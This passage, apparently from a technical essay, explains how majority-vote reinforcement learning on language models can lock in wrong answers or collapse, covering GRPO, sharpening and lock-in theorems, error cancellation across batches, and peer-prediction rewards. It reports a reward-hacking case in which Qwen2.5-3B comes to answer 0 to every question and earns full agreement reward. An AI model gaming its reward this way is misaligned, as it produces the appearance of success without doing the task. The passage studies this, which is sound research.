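Zuo and colleagues mainly used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt's reward with the average for that question. If all the attempts agree, they earn the same reward, so the question has no effect on the update.

In early results, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a hard competition for school students, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

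This works on AIME even though the majority answer was right on only 37% of questions at first. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the individual rewards were nevertheless correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of its attempts, so most wrong attempts didn't match the wrong majority and correctly received a 0. But the 92% figure makes the rewards look slightly better than they are, because when the majority is wrong, only attempts that give its false answer earn a 1.

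### How far this is a coordination game

Majority-vote training has the same reward as a coordination game. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, note that a model could collect the full reward by answering "0" to every maths problem, just as two players in a coordination game could by always saying 1.

The players, however, are 64 samples from one model. They share a single policy, the set of probabilities the model gives to its possible outputs. None has a private signal, and they differ only by chance. Each sample is generated without reference to the others, so it can't abandon a correct answer for strategic reasons, as the bilingual worker might. It also can't deviate from an equilibrium on its own, because each update changes the policy that produces all later samples.

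*Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* describes reinforcement learners that are unaware of any game but whose behaviour still follows equations from game theory.

Majority-vote training resembles a learning population more than two people trying to guess each other's thoughts. The probability that the model gives an answer corresponds to the share of the population that gives it. But honesty isn't one of the available strategies, because a model that answers correctly in 40% of its attempts isn't lying in the other 60%. The reward can only make some of its answers more common and others rarer.

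### Two answers and three samples

The simplest case has two possible answers, A and B, and three samples per vote. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculated the average effect of one update.

Let *p* be the probability that the model answers A. Training changes the log-odds of A, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which are zero when *p* is 50% and positive when it is higher. In the basic form of reinforcement learning, each rewarded A contributes 1 − *p* to the update, each rewarded B contributes −*p*, and each unrewarded sample contributes zero. The log-odds change by the average of the three samples' contributions, multiplied by the learning rate.

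| Samples | Probability | Samples that earn 1 | Change in the log-odds of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three As | *p*³ | All three | 1 − *p* |
| Two As, one B | 3*p*²(1 − *p*) | The two As | ⅔(1 − *p*) |
| One A, two Bs | 3*p*(1 − *p*)² | The two Bs | −⅔*p* |
| Three Bs | (1 − *p*)³ | All three | −*p* |

To get the average change, we multiply each change by its probability and add them up. The two middle rows cancel, because one gives 2*p*²(1 − *p*)² and the other gives the same amount with a minus sign. This leaves

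*p*³(1 − *p*) − *p*(1 − *p*)³ = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

The sign of the last factor determines the direction of the change. If A is correct and starts at 40%, the average change is 0.4 × 0.6 × (−0.2) = −0.048, so training makes the correct answer less likely. If A starts at 60%, training makes it more likely by the same amount. The boundary is 50%, as in replicator dynamics for a population split between two constant answers.

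The first factors, *p*(1 − *p*), make the change small when the model is nearly certain. At 1%, the average change is about −0.01. The probability of a correct answer that has become this rare falls slowly, but on average it does not recover.

Unanimous votes produce no update in GRPO, so only the two middle rows count. They no longer cancel, because GRPO also makes the losing sample less likely. Ding shows that the average change is then √2 times as large, with the same sign. With more samples per vote, the size of the change varies in a more complicated way, but the boundary stays at 50%.

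These are averages, and a single vote can go the other way. With three samples, a correct answer that the model gives 40% of the time still wins the vote about 35% of the time. With 64 samples, it wins only about 5% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. Drawing more samples therefore makes a correct minority answer less likely to win. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates error due to the model's own bias from error due to the luck of a small sample. It tries to reduce only the harm from the second, because the first is generally impossible to identify without outside information.

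With more than two possible answers, the correct one doesn't need a probability of 50% to win. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, prove that, on average, the most likely answer gains on every other answer if each answer has its own adjustable score. Scattered errors are therefore much less dangerous than a shared misconception. A correct answer at 40% will tend to rise if six wrong answers have 10% each, and to fall if one wrong answer has 45%.

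### The sharpening theorem

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies where this process ends. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and "unsupervised" means without known answers. The paper starts from a common training objective, the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference version of the model. A number β sets the strength of the penalty.

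Suppose the majority answer has probability *p*, and the trainer keeps using the result of one vote until the model reaches the best balance between reward and penalty. The majority answer's new probability is

*p*\* = *p*e^(1/β) ÷ (*p*e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). In practice, the trainer makes one update and then holds another vote, so the model moves only part of the way from *p* to *p*\*.

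The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The majority answer is the same in every round.
- Each update covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to *p*\*.

Under these assumptions, the probability of the initial majority answer converges geometrically to 1, meaning that the total probability of all other answers eventually shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round. If every update moves all the way to its target, the factor by which it shrinks each round approaches e^(−1/β).

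With β = 1 and full updates, a correct answer that starts at 40% against a single wrong answer falls to 20% after one round, then to 8%, 3% and 1%. By the same theorem, if the majority is right, the errors disappear instead. In the limit, the lines of reasoning that lead to the majority answer keep their original proportions, so the theorem describes a model that stops giving its other answers without getting better at reasoning.

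He and colleagues checked this on four MATH-500 questions, training on each one separately with 1,024 samples per vote. None of the majority answers changed. One of them made up only 6.6% of the samples at the first step but 99% by the fiftieth, so even an answer with few votes can take over if each of its rivals has fewer.

The theorem depends heavily on the first assumption. A vote among 1,024 samples rarely picks the wrong leader by chance, but He and colleagues normally used eight. If two answers start nearly tied, a few chance votes may change which one leads, and we can't use the theorem to predict which will win.

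The proof also assumes that the trainer measures the penalty from the latest version of the model in each round. If the trainer always measured it from the original model, the majority answer's odds could rise to only e^(1/β) times their starting value. With β = 1, a wrong answer that started at 60% would stop at about 80%. A strong penalty of this kind would limit both the damage from a wrong majority and the benefit from a right one.

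### Accuracy rises, then falls

A model usually trains on many questions at once, some with a correct majority and some without. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on three competitions. For a while, the majority-vote reward worked at least as well as a reward based on the true answers. As training went on, the samples agreed more and the majority-vote reward kept rising, but accuracy fell.

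To find settings that would prevent this, they varied the randomness of the samples, the size of the penalty, the number of samples and the number of questions in each update. They also tried four other rewards based on the model's own confidence. The model eventually got worse under nearly every combination. Even when they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

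He and colleagues conclude that the settings affect when a model collapses but not whether it does. That is probably too strong a claim about all models. In another of their experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave almost no correct rewards by step 200, and Llama-3.1-8B had failed by step 40. But a Qwen model of similar size, already trained on reasoning from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept its rewards more than 80% correct throughout the run. It might have collapsed later, but the run doesn't show that it would.

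Accuracy can also level off instead of falling. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 using majority votes and, for comparison, the correct answers. With majority votes, agreement quickly reached its maximum and accuracy stopped improving around step 125. The table gives the final accuracy on AIME and the easier MATH-500.

| Reward | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
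|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5% | 59.1% |
| Majority vote | 22.1% | 80.4% |
| Correct answers | 62.7% | 90.8% |

Majority voting achieved about two thirds of the possible gain on MATH-500 but only about a quarter on AIME. This fits the two-answer calculation, because MATH-500 is easier and a model's most common answer is more often right on easier questions. The gap also qualifies Zuo and colleagues' finding that majority voting did nearly as well as training on the correct answers, since they made that comparison on MATH-500.

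### What happens to individual questions

Average accuracy can rise while the model gets worse at some questions. He and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, for 100 rounds each. Here they replaced the majority vote with an entropy reward, which gives a higher score to an attempt whose words the model assigns high probability. Like a majority vote, this reinforces whatever the model already tends to produce.

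In 22 of the 25 cases, the model's default answer, the one it gave when it always chose the likeliest next word, was either right both before and after training or wrong both times, and training only made the model more confident. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. In the two cases that improved, the attempt with the highest reward was usually correct even though the default answer was wrong. The experiment supports the idea of sharpening, but only indirectly for majority votes, since it used a different reward.

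*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai et al., 2026) tracks individual questions through majority-vote training. It sorts them by how often each of three models answered them correctly before and after training. In the main comparison, the models reliably solved 44.5% of questions before training. They learned to solve only 0.7% that they couldn't solve before, and got worse at 21.6%.

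The results depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B got worse at 53.8% of the questions, compared with 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B already solved about three quarters of its problems reliably, so its majority votes mostly reinforced correct answers.

Lin and colleagues describe the questions that got worse as going from correct to incorrect, but Llama must still get some of them right part of the time. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. If it had ended up wrong on every question that got worse, which was 53.8% of them, its accuracy could have been no higher than 46.2%.

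Among the MATH-500 questions that Llama got worse at or never solved, the correct answer won about 58% of votes early in training and almost none by the final third. Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the correct answer can still win, the extinction window. They also found that changes in the majority answer from one step to the next became frequent and then rare, and that accuracy visibly dropped only after that. A trainer could use these changes as a warning, because counting them doesn't require knowing any correct answers. Others, including Mehrish and Vascon (2026) in *CoRE*, have tried to rescue correct minority answers by replacing the vote.

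### The lock-in law

Hwang and colleagues calculated the probability that each answer wins when two answers start nearly tied and ahead of the rest. Near a tie, the average push is close to zero, so luck in individual votes decides which answer moves ahead. Once one answer leads, the average push favours it and widens the lead. An early lucky vote therefore matters much more than a late one.

If each answer has its own score and the training steps are small, the law is

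*P*(runner-up wins) ≈ 1 − Φ(*g* ÷ (σ√η))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *g* is the leader's initial advantage, measured as the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the runner-up's.
- η is the effective step size, which is the learning rate multiplied by how strongly an update moves the gap between the two answers.
- σ measures the total luck in the votes, with early votes counting most.
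- Φ(*x*) is the probability that a random number from the standard bell curve is below *x*.

The runner-up wins if its accumulated luck exceeds its initial gap behind the leader. As the steps get smaller, the chance that a third answer wins falls to zero.

With two answers and three samples, σ is 2/3 if the trainer compares each reward with the group's average. The law then gives these chances for a correct answer that starts tied or behind.

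| Correct answer's initial probability | Chance of winning with η = 0.1 | Chance of winning with η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 48% | 35% | 11% |
| 45% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 3% | practically none |

With smaller steps, training takes more votes to settle on an answer, so chance matters less and the answer that starts ahead wins more reliably. This helps if that answer is correct. The table also shows that the outcome is uncertain only within a narrow range of starting shares, since a correct answer that starts at 40% is already almost certain to lose.

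### Forecasting the winner

In a real network, the answers don't have separate scores. An update that makes option C less likely may also lower the score of option A, because both depend on the same parameters. As the unpopular options lose votes, they can drag one of the two leaders down with them. Hwang and colleagues call this spillover, and it means that an exact tie is no longer an even race. They correct the law by adding a term *B* to the initial gap:

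*P*(runner-up wins) ≈ 1 − Φ((*g* + *B*) ÷ (σ√η))

*B* is positive if spillover helps the leader and negative if it helps the runner-up. One can calculate *B* before training by measuring how an update to each answer's score would move the other scores. Spillover also adds some noise, which changes σ slightly.

They tested their forecasts on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with ten options. For each of three models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-1B), they chose 500 questions, excluding any where the model already gave one option a probability of at least 95%. In the main tests, each run trained a model on one question until one option's probability reached 95%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions, so the correct answer could win only by overtaking the leader.

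Before any training, they simulated each run 2,000 times, using the measured links between the scores and assuming these links would stay fixed. They compared the simulation's forecasts with those of a statistical model that used the initial probabilities and, unlike the simulation, the outcomes of other runs. They scored both sets of forecasts by average squared error (the Brier score), which is 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.25 for always saying 50%. The simulation's score was better by 0.057 to 0.084 in tests covering all three models and several training settings.

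The corrected formula scored only about 0.002 worse than the simulation. Hwang and colleagues had fixed its code before comparing it with the outcomes, but calculated its forecasts only after training. The simple law without spillover did much worse. For two of the models, fitting it to the results required a step size 12 to 40 times too large, because the effect of spillover had to be counted as chance.

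The forecasts were better at ranking questions by risk than at giving exact probabilities. They were somewhat too confident for the two smaller models and too cautious for the larger one. The formula also leaves out cases where a third answer catches up with the top two, though a check before training can identify most of these.

Hwang and colleagues continued some of the training for 300 steps, and on the 1,792 questions where one answer had reached 95%, no other answer ever overtook it. We would expect this from the two-answer example, because at 95% the leading answer's advantage is 2.9 on the logarithmic scale, while the typical effect of luck over a whole race is only about 0.2 when η is 0.1.

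In all these runs, models answered with a single letter and no reasoning before it. When a model writes a page of reasoning first, an update changes the probabilities of thousands of words, and nobody has yet shown that the law can predict the result.

Theories about a single question also can't explain one of Zuo and colleagues' best results. On AMC, another maths competition, a small Qwen model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 percentage points above the accuracy of its initial majority votes. Training could not have done this by only making each initial majority answer more likely. Some questions must have benefited from training on others, which is plausible because the model uses the same parameters to answer them all. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, estimate that with the usual number of questions per update, a question's own votes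 account for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it.

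## When errors cancel across questions and when every answer becomes the same

If the votes on a question hardly affect how the model learns to answer it, training can help even where those votes are wrong. Before Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 500 questions of MATH-500, the majority answer among 64 samples was correct on 66.4%. After training, it was correct on 85.2%, a net gain of 94 questions. Strengthening the initial majority answers can't explain this gain.

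He and colleagues tested an extreme case by picking 32 maths problems on which the most common of 64 answers was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. During training on these problems, the most common answer was right on one or two at a few early steps and on none after step 100. The model still improved on two competitions it wasn't training on, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

### How wrong votes can cancel

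Wilson and colleagues explain such gains by looking at whole updates, each of which combines the votes on a batch of questions (256 in their main experiment). On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small training step on one question changed the model's output for that question less than twice as much as a step on a different question did. In a large batch, most of the change in the model's output for a question therefore comes from training on the other questions. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but Wilson and colleagues calculated that the whole update would make correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

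Each question's contribution can be drawn as an arrow showing which way it would move the parameters. A wrong vote gives a different arrow from the true answer, and the difference between the two is that question's error. If the errors point in unrelated directions, the length of their sum grows only with the square root of their number, as in a random walk. The arrows from true answers partly point the same way, so in a large batch the length of their sum grows almost in proportion to the number of questions.

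Wilson and colleagues split the update from votes into two parts:

vote update = (1 − *β*) × true update + sideways part

The true update is the one that correct answers would have produced. The *shrinkage*, *β*, is the fraction of the true update that is missing from the update the votes produce. The *misdirection*, *R*, is the length of the part of the voted update perpendicular to the true update, divided by the length of the true update. Shrinkage only slows training, as a lower learning rate would, but misdirection changes what the model learns.

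Suppose a batch has *B* questions, a fraction *ε* of them have wrong votes, and a typical error is as long as a typical arrow from a true answer. Then

*R*² = *ε* × [1 + (*εB* − 1)*ρ*ₑ] ÷ [1 + (*B* − 1)*ρ*ₜ]

where *ρ*ₑ measures how well the errors on different questions line up, and *ρ*ₜ does the same for the arrows from true answers. Both are 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. The table gives *R* when half the votes are wrong and *ρ*ₜ is 0.02.

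| Questions in the batch | Errors unrelated (*ρ*ₑ = 0) | Errors as aligned as the truth (*ρ*ₑ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Larger batches remove misdirection if the errors are unrelated, even when half the votes are wrong. In this example, *R* stays at or above 0.5 for every batch size if the errors share a direction.

In Qwen3-4B-Base, the measured alignment of arrows from true answers was 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. For arrows from wrong answers, it was at most 0.0004, about what a random reward produces.

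### Five models

Wilson and colleagues tested how much votes change the direction of an update by splitting the questions into two halves and comparing the updates from each. They used the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Even true answers give different updates in the two halves, because much of each question's contribution is specific to that question. The cosine between the two true-answer updates is therefore the fair baseline.

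| Model | True answers in both halves | Votes in one half, true answers in the other | Estimate without sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 |

The last column estimates what the cosine would be with unlimited questions, and values slightly above 1 are due to estimation error. On average, then, votes and true answers move all five models in the same direction.

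These figures leave out questions on which all 16 attempts were right or all were wrong, because true answers produce no update there. For Qwen3-4B-Base, that excludes 92 of 256 questions. These include the hardest ones, where the model never finds the right answer but the agreement reward can still favor a popular wrong one. Including the excluded questions barely changed the estimate, which fell to 0.985, but raised the misdirection in a single batch from 0.43 to 0.75. Errors in an ordinary batch therefore cancel much less completely than it appears from the table.

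### Random errors and errors with a pattern

The theory predicts that the number of wrong rewards matters less than whether they follow a pattern. Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting the true rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways. First, they flipped rewards at random. With 30% flipped, a correct attempt earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.3. The gap falls from 1 to 0.4, so the average update is 40% as large but points the same way. Second, they flipped the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct attempts wrong and the shortest wrong attempts right.

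| Share of rewards flipped | Cosine with the true update, random flips | Cosine with the true update, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

When 30% of rewards are flipped based on length, training moves the model slightly away from the truth. Length is a shared cue, as it was for the essay graders, and it does damage because it favours the same kind of attempt on every question. Majority votes gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of attempts in this test, and their cosine was 1.00.

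In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested errors more like those that voting produces. On a random share of questions, they replaced the true answer with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept improving on maths and science with up to 70% of the answers wrong. Llama models on the same subjects, and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, did worse once half were wrong.

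Unrelated errors can't be the whole explanation for that difference, because Wilson and colleagues found them in Llama too. One possible reason is that Llama's updates from true answers agree less across questions (0.37 and 0.44 in the table of five models), so a weaker common signal remains after the errors cancel. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models learned earlier. On maths problems, the steps Llama wrote out often didn't support its final answer even when that answer was right, which suggests memorisation.

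### True answers still end ahead

Two training runs can agree at each step and still produce different models. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions in the same order, once with votes and once with true answers, and tested both versions on MATH-500 after 20 steps.

| Reward | Gain in single-attempt accuracy | Accuracy of the majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 74.7% |
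| Majority vote | 23.7 points | 77.2% |
| True answers | 26.2 points | 84.5% |

Rewards based on votes produced about nine tenths of the gain for a single attempt but only a quarter of the gain for the majority answer. The model mostly learned to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting.

Some majorities did improve on questions outside the training set. Of the 66 hardest MATH-500 questions that began with a wrong majority, 13 (20%) had a right one after 20 steps. Resampling from the same model corrected a wrong majority only 7% of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. The rise to 85.2% is larger partly because Zuo and colleagues trained a different model directly on the test questions.

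Wilson and colleagues couldn't fully explain why true answers finish ahead. Doubling the batch didn't clearly close the gap. Over nine steps, the errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for true updates and 0.001 for a random reward. The errors therefore added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would, though nine steps is a short stretch of training.

Some of the change that votes and true answers both produce in the model may also have little to do with reasoning. An attempt without a readable final answer earns nothing under either reward, so both teach the model to finish in the required format. In the run with true answers, the share of attempts with a readable final answer rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps. Learning the format could also help explain why training on 32 wrong majorities helped somewhat.

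### A tilt that every question feeds

Ding studied the effect of parameter changes that move every answer the same way, such as a preference for short answers or for a particular number. Each question's votes can strengthen such a preference, so the signals from all the questions add up.

In the simplest version, there are *N* questions with the same two possible answers, A and B. The log-odds of A on question *i* are

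*z*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ + *λv*

The parameter *u*ᵢ affects only that question, while *v* affects all of them, and *λ* measures how strongly. With three samples per vote, the average push on a question that gives A with probability *p* is *F* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), as in the case of a single question. At each step, the log-odds change on average by

(*η*/*N*) × *F*(*z*ᵢ) + *ηλ*² × (average of *F* over all questions)

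where *η* is the learning rate. The first term is the question's own lock-in. It shrinks as *N* grows because each question gets a smaller share of the training. The second term doesn't shrink, because *v* learns from whichever questions come up.

Suppose half the questions favour A and half favour B, all with equal confidence. Their effects on *v* cancel. Suppose a few chance votes then shift every question's log-odds towards A by 0.1.

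| Probability of the favoured answer before the tilt | Push towards A from a question that favours A | Push towards B from a question that favours B | What happens to the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0.067 | 0.047 | It grows |
| 90% | 0.068 | 0.076 | It shrinks |

A question's push is strongest at 79% confidence. Below that, the push grows with confidence, so a tilt towards A strengthens the push towards A and weakens the opposing one. Above 79%, the tilt has the opposite effect.

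### The race and the critical number

So two things happen at once. The tilt grows while questions are undecided, and each question's own votes carry it towards 79%, where the growth stops. Write *a* for the log-odds of the favoured answer and *w* for the tilt. Then *a* rises at the rate *ηF*(*a*)/*N*, and *w* grows at the rate *ηλ*²*F*′(*a*)*w*, where *F*′ is the slope of *F*. Dividing the second by the first removes time:

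change in ln *w* per unit of *a* = *λ*²*N* × *F*′(*a*) ÷ *F*(*a*)

Adding this up from the starting confidence to 79% gives the total growth. The tilt multiplies by e^Λ, where

Λ = *λ*²*N* × ln(*F*\* ÷ *F*(*a*))

*F*(*a*) is now the push at the start, and *F*\* is the strongest push, about 0.096. If the tilt starts at size *δ*, it becomes large enough to change answers when *δ*e^Λ is roughly 1. The critical number of questions is therefore

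*N*꜀ ≈ ln(1/*δ*) ÷ [*λ*² × ln(*F*\* ÷ *F*(*a*))]

With *λ* = 0.1 and a starting confidence of 62%, the logarithm in the brackets is 0.51. A tilt then grows by a factor of 1.7 with 100 questions, 13 with 500, and about 170 with 1,000. With enough questions, the ones that favoured B switch to A before they can settle, so all the questions end up with the same answer and the reward reaches its maximum.

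In a neural network, training on one question can also work against collapse by making the model more confident in its existing answers to other questions, whatever those answers are. This gets questions past 79% sooner, and if the effect is strong enough, the theory predicts that no number of questions will cause a collapse.

### Tests on a small network

Ding first simulated the model with real sampling and voting. The initial majority was right on 80% of questions. With *λ* = 0.1 and 62% confidence, half the runs collapsed at about 536 questions. Well above that number, the reward rose to nearly 1 while accuracy fell to 50%. Multiplying *λ* by eight cut the critical number from 5,750 to 60, slightly more than the inverse-square drop the formula predicts. The answers to questions that started well above 79% never changed, even in much longer runs. These results confirm the mathematics,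 but they come from the same simple model that produced the formula.

A harder test used a small Transformer, the kind of network behind language models. The task was to determine whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. After brief training on correct answers, the model was right 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the version. Ding then trained it on its own votes, and in many runs it ended up giving the same answer to every question.

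To test whether a shared direction caused the collapses, Ding changed the network's output to the difference between its responses to the original digits and to the same digits with the two halves swapped. Anything that moved both responses equally then cancelled out. None of the 168 runs with this change collapsed. When Ding put back a shared tilt at least as strong as a question's effect on itself, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is strong evidence that the shared direction caused the collapses in this network.

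Ding had less success predicting which networks would collapse. The method was to measure each network before it trained on votes, then use the measurements to simulate what would happen.

- The simulations gave an average collapse risk of 46%, but 71% of the 924 runs collapsed.
- They predicted the more common outcome in 71% of the 154 combinations of network and number of questions. Always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%.
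- In 43 combinations most runs collapsed although the simulation predicted stability, and the reverse happened only once.

The simulations were better at ranking runs by risk. When one run collapsed and another didn't, they gave the collapsed run the higher risk about 87% of the time, though mostly by distinguishing networks with a shared direction from those without. One unmodified network started with almost every question outside the range where a tilt can grow, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. Links between questions can change during training, and in one modified network most of the protective effect disappeared within a single pass through the questions. Such changes don't explain the wrong predictions for the unmodified networks, where the links changed much less.

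Ding also tried adding a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common overall. A large enough bonus stopped the network from giving everything the same answer, but its accuracy was still close to 50%. It had learned a rule that gave confident, balanced answers unrelated to the sums. Ruling out constant answers still allowed another kind of wrong agreement, much as payments that compare different questions still allow agreement based on shared cues.

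### How many questions are too many?

He and colleagues found the pattern that Ding set out to explain. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random sets of 32 to 16,384 maths problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Training was stable on sets of 32 and 128. With 512 or more, the majority-vote reward kept rising while the model got worse. In three repetitions, training never collapsed on sets of 32 and always collapsed on sets of 512.

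Extra practice on each problem can't be the cause, because a problem in a set of 32 came up 600 times and one in a set of 512 came up fewer than 40 times. He et al. suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems through small, local changes, whereas training on a large set changes its general behaviour. Consistent with this, the model moved about twice as far from its starting point with 512 problems as with 32. Ding's theory offers the explanation that, with few problems, the model soon becomes confident in its answer to each one, and that problem then stops adding to a bias shared across problems.

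The match is only qualitative. He and colleagues did not test any size between 128 and 512, and Ding has not measured *λ* or *δ* in a pretrained language model. The simulated threshold of 536 depends on a value of *λ* that Ding chose, so its closeness to 512 is not meaningful. The critical number also varies with the model. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), accuracy under majority voting fell sharply for three Qwen models trained on the MATH dataset, but Rahman and colleagues found that a small Qwen model specialised in maths stayed stable on 1,024 maths problems.

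### Correct working, then 0

Rahman and colleagues saw the extreme case in a less specialised model, Qwen2.5-3B, which they trained on 1,024 science questions with a majority-vote reward. It improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. They print two of its attempts from step 846. In one, on preparing a sugar solution, the model correctly works out that it needs 68.4 grams of sucrose. In the other, on the top speed of a wheel, it reaches the right formula. Yet both attempts give 0 as the final answer and earn the full reward. According to Rahman and colleagues, the model had come to answer 0 regardless of the question.

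This is the constant-answer equilibrium, the language-model version of two players who always say 1. Since GRPO makes no update when all the samples agree, the votes can't move the model out of it. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) predicts that votes will be useful as long as the majority is more accurate than a single attempt, which is no longer true once every attempt gives the answer 0.

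Training alone can produce this result, even though the model may look like the bilingual worker who hides the right translation. A final answer of 0 can match on any question, unlike the working above it.

Ding's theory explains why a common preference would spread, but less clearly how this one began. The model assumes that all questions share a short list of answers and that no answer is favored at the start. But hardly any attempts at the sucrose question can have ended in 0 at first, and an answer that almost never appears is barely reinforced.

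### Do the two accounts conflict?

Wilson and colleagues find that errors cancel, while Ding predicts that one shared error can take over. Both can be right if they describe different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues measured errors during the first 20 steps, less than a fifth of one pass through 29,000 problems. Qwen2.5-3B collapsed much later, after about 500 steps. The early stage can be short, though. Llama-3.1-8B had failed by step 40, and three models failed within 22 steps when He and colleagues used settings that speed up collapse. In Ding's theory, a tilt starts tiny and grows exponentially, so measurements near the start should show almost no common direction even in a run that later collapses. Once the tilt is large, it is the kind of aligned error that Wilson and colleagues say a large batch can't remove.

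The two also agree about batch size. Wilson and colleagues show that a larger batch makes a single update more accurate. In Ding's simulations, a larger batch also makes the initial tilt smaller, but the tilt grows exponentially and soon makes up for the smaller start. Making the batch 16 times as large raised the critical number of questions by a factor of only 2.2.

Wilson and colleagues expect trouble where a model already has the same misconception on many questions. Ding's simulated model had no such misconception, and its majority answers were right 80% of the time at the start, but training still produced an error shared across questions. A check of the initial answers could therefore miss the risk.

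The two papers' practical advice also differs. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied questions, and warn that errors may build up if training keeps repeating the same ones. He and colleagues' results count against that warning, at least for small sets, because 32 problems repeated 600 times each never caused a collapse. Errors did build up on the problems chosen for their wrong majorities, but did not spread to others. Variety may help at each step but be dangerous over a long run if it keeps many questions undecided while a tilt grows.

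One could test this by measuring the alignment of errors throughout a run that ends with the same answer to every question. If Ding is right, alignment should rise before accuracy falls, and it should stay low in a run with only a few dozen questions.

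## Changing the reward so that truth wins in model training

A trainer whose model ends up answering 0 to every question has much the same problem as a collector whose players always say 1. Miller and colleagues' solution for human players was to reward a report for how well it predicts other reports. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapted this idea to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, hoping that a small model could check the answers of much larger ones.

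### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, then compares them in pairs. For a pair called Alice and Bob, it scores Alice's answer in three steps:

1. The expert estimates the probability of Bob's answer without seeing Alice's.
2. It estimates the same probability again after seeing Alice's answer.
3. Alice gains the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.

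Her total score adds this up over all the other participants *t* and all the experts *j*:

score = Σ [ln *P*ⱼ(*A*ₜ | *A*ₛ) − ln *P*ⱼ(*A*ₜ)]

Here *A*ₛ is Alice's answer and *A*ₜ is another participant's. The expert first receives both participants' answers to three earlier questions, which provide some evidence of how their answers are related. The score covers the full text of an answer, including the reasoning, so it works for essays and long arguments, which have no short answer to vote on.

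In the 50/50 running example, suppose the expert knows that both players are honest. Seeing Alice's report raises the probability the expert assigns to Bob's report from 50% to 62.5% if the two match and lowers it to 37.5% if they don't. Alice gains 0.22 for a match and loses 0.29 for a mismatch, for an average gain of 0.032. If everyone always says 1, the expert is already certain what Bob will say, so Alice gains nothing.

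Qiu and colleagues prove that if participants and experts all share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average score. The proof uses information monotonicity, because an honest participant's average score measures how much information her signal carries about the other signals.

The theorem allows ties, so players can still earn 0.032, the same as for honesty, if they all swap the two answers. It also assumes that each player has one private signal and bases its report only on that, so it doesn't cover shared cues. If both players can see the coloured dot beside each question and report its colour, each earns ln 2, or 0.69, about 22 times as much as for honesty. Reporting a sincere misconception still counts as honest.

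Models trained on different data may not share a prior. A second theorem covers this case if there are many participants and experts, whose priors are all drawn from the same population and don't differ too much. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, meaning that a participant can gain only a little by deviating alone. But the theorem doesn't show that honesty earns the highest reward.

### A training test with a tiny expert

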